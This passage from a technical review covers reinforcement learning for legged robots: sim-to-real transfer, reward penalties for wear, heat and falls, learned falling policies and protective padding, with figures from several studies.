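3. They added this network to a simulator that ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and trained the policy there. To allow for measurement errors, they used 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions.
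4. They copied the finished policy to the real robot.

The network's predictions were off by 0.74 newton metres on average, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed the motors respond instantly. The team also trained policies with the instant-response model and with a detailed hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling, and the limbs shook violently. Training in an inaccurate simulator can therefore lead to the kind of rough movement that simulation is meant to avoid.

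With the actuator network, the simulation ran nine days of practice in four hours of computing. The resulting policy used 23% to 36% less torque than ANYmal's earlier gaits. A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres a second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record, but it pushed the joints to their maximum torque and speed. The team used the policies for more than three months without changing them, even after fitting a drive with a spring three times as stiff. The team does not report gear wear over that period.

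### Penalties for damage the simulator cannot show

A simulated gearbox does not wear out, so the designer has to discourage damage through the reward. Hwangbo and colleagues penalised torque, joint speed, slipping feet and sudden changes in torque. They trained a separate policy to get up after a fall, and also penalised it for hard impacts on the body and for limbs hitting each other.

Large penalties at the start would have taught the robot to stand still, as Schuitema had warned about Leo. The team therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and rose towards 1 with every update:

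k ← k^0.997

The penalty factor k takes about 800 updates to reach 0.9. The simulated robot first learned to walk and then to walk more gently. On hardware, this order would be harmful because the roughest movements would come when the penalties were weakest.

The policy for getting up took about a week to develop, compared with two days for walking, partly because dangers such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts were difficult to express in the reward. The policy worked on the first attempt on the real robot, but the team had to relax the limits on joint speed to reach a 100% success rate.

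Some teams have added heat to their simulations. Qian and colleagues built a thermal model of a whole robot dog into the simulator and penalised overheating. With a 3 kg load, the real robot kept all its motors below the temperature limit. But it walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses this with a second policy that adjusts the robot's movements according to motor temperature.

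Heat also builds up too slowly for a program with a short horizon to learn from it. Ségas and colleagues solved this for the Unitree Go2 by penalising the temperature that each motor would eventually reach. Their thermal model, fitted to two runs of one robot, predicted motor temperatures on other Go2 robots with an average error below 1 °C. It can calculate the final temperatures from the torques and joint speeds of a steady gait, and the reward penalises the highest ones. When the robot changes its gait, the prediction changes within a stride, so the penalty comes soon enough for the program to learn from it, and the policy does not need the current temperature as an input.

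A similar penalty could work for gear fatigue, because each knock uses up a share of the gear's life, but the data needed to calculate that share accurately is hard to collect. ANYmal's motor model needed only four minutes of measurements because every sample included a torque. Each gear provides only one lifetime measurement, and getting it means running the gear until it breaks, which took hours in Meijdam's tests.

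### Jittering feet and a changed ranking

A program can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. In early experiments with the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found policies that earned high rewards by jittering the robot's feet. The policies' commands jumped rapidly between extremes, and errors in the simulated contact between foot and floor let the robot slide forwards. The real robot could not move this way. The team fixed this by adjusting the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until jittering no longer moved the robot.

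The paper does not report whether the jittering damaged the real robot. But rapid reversals are hard on gears, so such a policy could wear out a robot without moving it forwards. A penalty for sudden commands would have reduced the reward for jittering.

In the main experiment, the team trained 2,304 policies in simulation for about 13 simulated hours each, or three and a half years in total. The real Open Ant broke one leg in about 20 hours of learning. At that rate, the same amount of practice on hardware would have broken about 1,500 legs. This is a very rough estimate, but it shows why such a large search would be impractical on a real robot.

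The team then ran a sample of the policies on the robot for ten minutes each. (The paper gives the sample size as ten but numbers the policies from 1 to 11.) All of them walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked only sixth on the robot. Some of the weaker policies tangled the cables much more often. The team had not varied the simulator's physics during training. Doing so might have made the results more consistent.

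A simulator that can't reliably rank policies by speed may also fail to identify the one that puts the least load on the gears. To find it, a laboratory would have to run several candidates on the robot and measure the loads.

### Falls after the transfer to hardware

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes transferring a policy from simulation to a six-legged, 32 kg robot built by Lenovo. The team varied several motor properties during training but left out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. At first, the real robot fell so often while walking forwards that the team had to use a tether.

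They used data from this faulty walking to train an actuator network like ANYmal's. The next policy walked steadily on flat ground but failed on stairs. After they added static friction to the simulation, the trained policy handled both. Leaving out this one property had led to falls that training in simulation was supposed to prevent, though the team does not report how often the robot fell or whether it broke.

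A sturdy robot can take such falls with much less damage and downtime. The Berkeley Humanoid is 85 cm tall, weighs 16 kg and was tested without arms. Liao and colleagues recorded 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. They report only two hardware failures, which they traced to loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had the robot walking again within three to five seconds.

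Liao and colleagues avoided soft couplings like Leo's because springs are hard to simulate. They relied instead on steel gears, light aluminium parts and motors that turn only nine times for each turn of a joint. The cables in most joints run through hollow shafts, which reduces wear from rubbing and pulling.

This record supports the view that hardware design matters, although there was no weaker robot for comparison. Two failures in 38 falls are compatible with a true rate from about one in 150 to one in six. If the robot had to fall 5,000 times to learn from scratch, as the simulated Leo did, the observed rate would mean about 260 failures. The Berkeley Humanoid was tough enough for testing finished policies but may not be for that much trial and error. Its designers say that training should simulate heat protection and motor limits.

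### Policies that learn how to fall

No walking policy can prevent every fall, so some teams train a separate policy to reduce the damage. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (Ma, Farshidian and Hutter, 2023) describes one for ALMA, a 58 kg four-legged robot with an arm. Each simulated attempt began with the motors off for up to 1.5 seconds, so the policy often took over in the middle of a fall. The policy lost points for collisions and sudden changes in momentum or force. Standing earned points only in the last two seconds of the attempt, so the robot had time to get up gently.

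In simulation, the robot got back up in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 95.2% for a policy that could not use the arm. The team also compared the learned policy with two common emergency responses, freezing the joints and damping, in which the motors resist movement without holding a position. The learned policy reduced impacts on the body, but peak forces inside the joints were only marginally lower than with damping. Ma and colleagues say these forces are a common cause of damage in heavy robots, so the practical benefit may be smaller than the reduction in body impacts suggests. They tested the policy on the real ALMA but did not measure these forces there. The policy also can't adapt if the fall breaks a motor.

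A reward for protecting the body can lead to damage. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for bracing itself with its arms. It pushed against the ground with straight arms, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The team then penalised impacts and joint loads without rewarding any particular movement. The robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spread the load, and a real G1 did the same when somebody pushed it over.

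In their simulations, an ordinary walking policy could also make a fall worse. Contact forces were higher when the G1 kept using one than when it held a default pose.

In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research based their reward on damage they had already seen, mostly to their two-legged robot's head, followed by its shoulders and elbows. They weighted impacts to the head at 4, the shoulders at 3, the elbows at 2, and the pelvis and legs at 1. The simulator sometimes calculated excessively large forces, so they capped each force at 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car. The cap kept training stable, but the penalty did not increase for impacts above it. The robot fell without damage in the real tests, but the team did not compare breakages with other ways of falling.

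### Measured impacts and broken humanoids

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a falling policy for the G1 with a network that predicts falls. The network typically detected a fall about 0.4 seconds before impact, then handed control to the falling policy. The reward penalized contact with the head or hands up to 2,000 times as heavily as contact with sturdy parts such as the torso. The table shows the average peak loads in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

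| Response to a fall | Contact force (N) | Joint torque (Nm) | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the walking policy | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Hold a default pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| Learned falling policy | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure is a 68% reduction in contact force compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which is easy to implement, the reduction was 59%. On the real robot, impulse (force added up over time) was 22% lower than with damping, similar to the reduction of about 18% predicted in simulation. This agreement is encouraging, but the real test did not confirm the larger reductions in peak force and torque.

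In tests of disturbed walking, the fall predictor wrongly classified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. At 50 checks a second, that rate would cause almost two false alarms a minute, but normal walking is probably easier to judge. Gentle pushes caused no false alarms on the real robot. Meng and colleagues say the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) uses vision to help a humanoid fall and stand up on more varied terrain.

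The clearest evidence about breakages comes from tests of padding. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a soft material that stiffens on impact. They first dropped separate joints from one metre. Unprotected joints jammed or deformed after about 20 drops, while padded ones still worked after more than 40.

The difference was larger for the whole robot. Without padding, it typically broke within three falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards or jammed motors. With padding, it survived more than 30 falls in a row without visible damage. The padding reduced the median pressure in the impact areas by 42%. It did not noticeably heat the motors during ten minutes of walking, but the team has not tested its long-term durability.

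Wang and colleagues also trained the robot to land on its padded parts. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed at this, so they had the policy imitate recorded demonstrations of safe falls. The robot survived these falls, but it had already survived with padding alone, so the experiment does not show how many breakages the policy prevented.

### When learning on the robot is worth the damage

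Lupu and colleagues argue that a robot should also learn from physical experience. When it does, it can't exploit a simulator's mistakes, and it can adapt to changes its designers did not foresee, such as the dust from the Open Ant's floor. But ANYmal's policies worked for months without further learning, so coping with such changes does not always require it.

Learning on hardware does not solve the problem of hidden wear either. A real gearbox has every effect that a simulator leaves out, but the learning program still needs a way to measure them.

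One compromise is to do the early learning in simulation and make only small adjustments on the physical robot, as with the ToddlerBot humanoid. This avoids most of the early falls, and training on the robot can still correct for errors in the simulation.

The amount of training done on hardware should depend on how much damage a fall does and how expensive the repair is. Training on hardware is reasonable for a robot as small and cheap to fix as the Open Ant. Wang and colleagues' unpadded humanoid needed structural or electrical repairs after at most a few falls, so it could not have learned to walk by a method that involves falling repeatedly.
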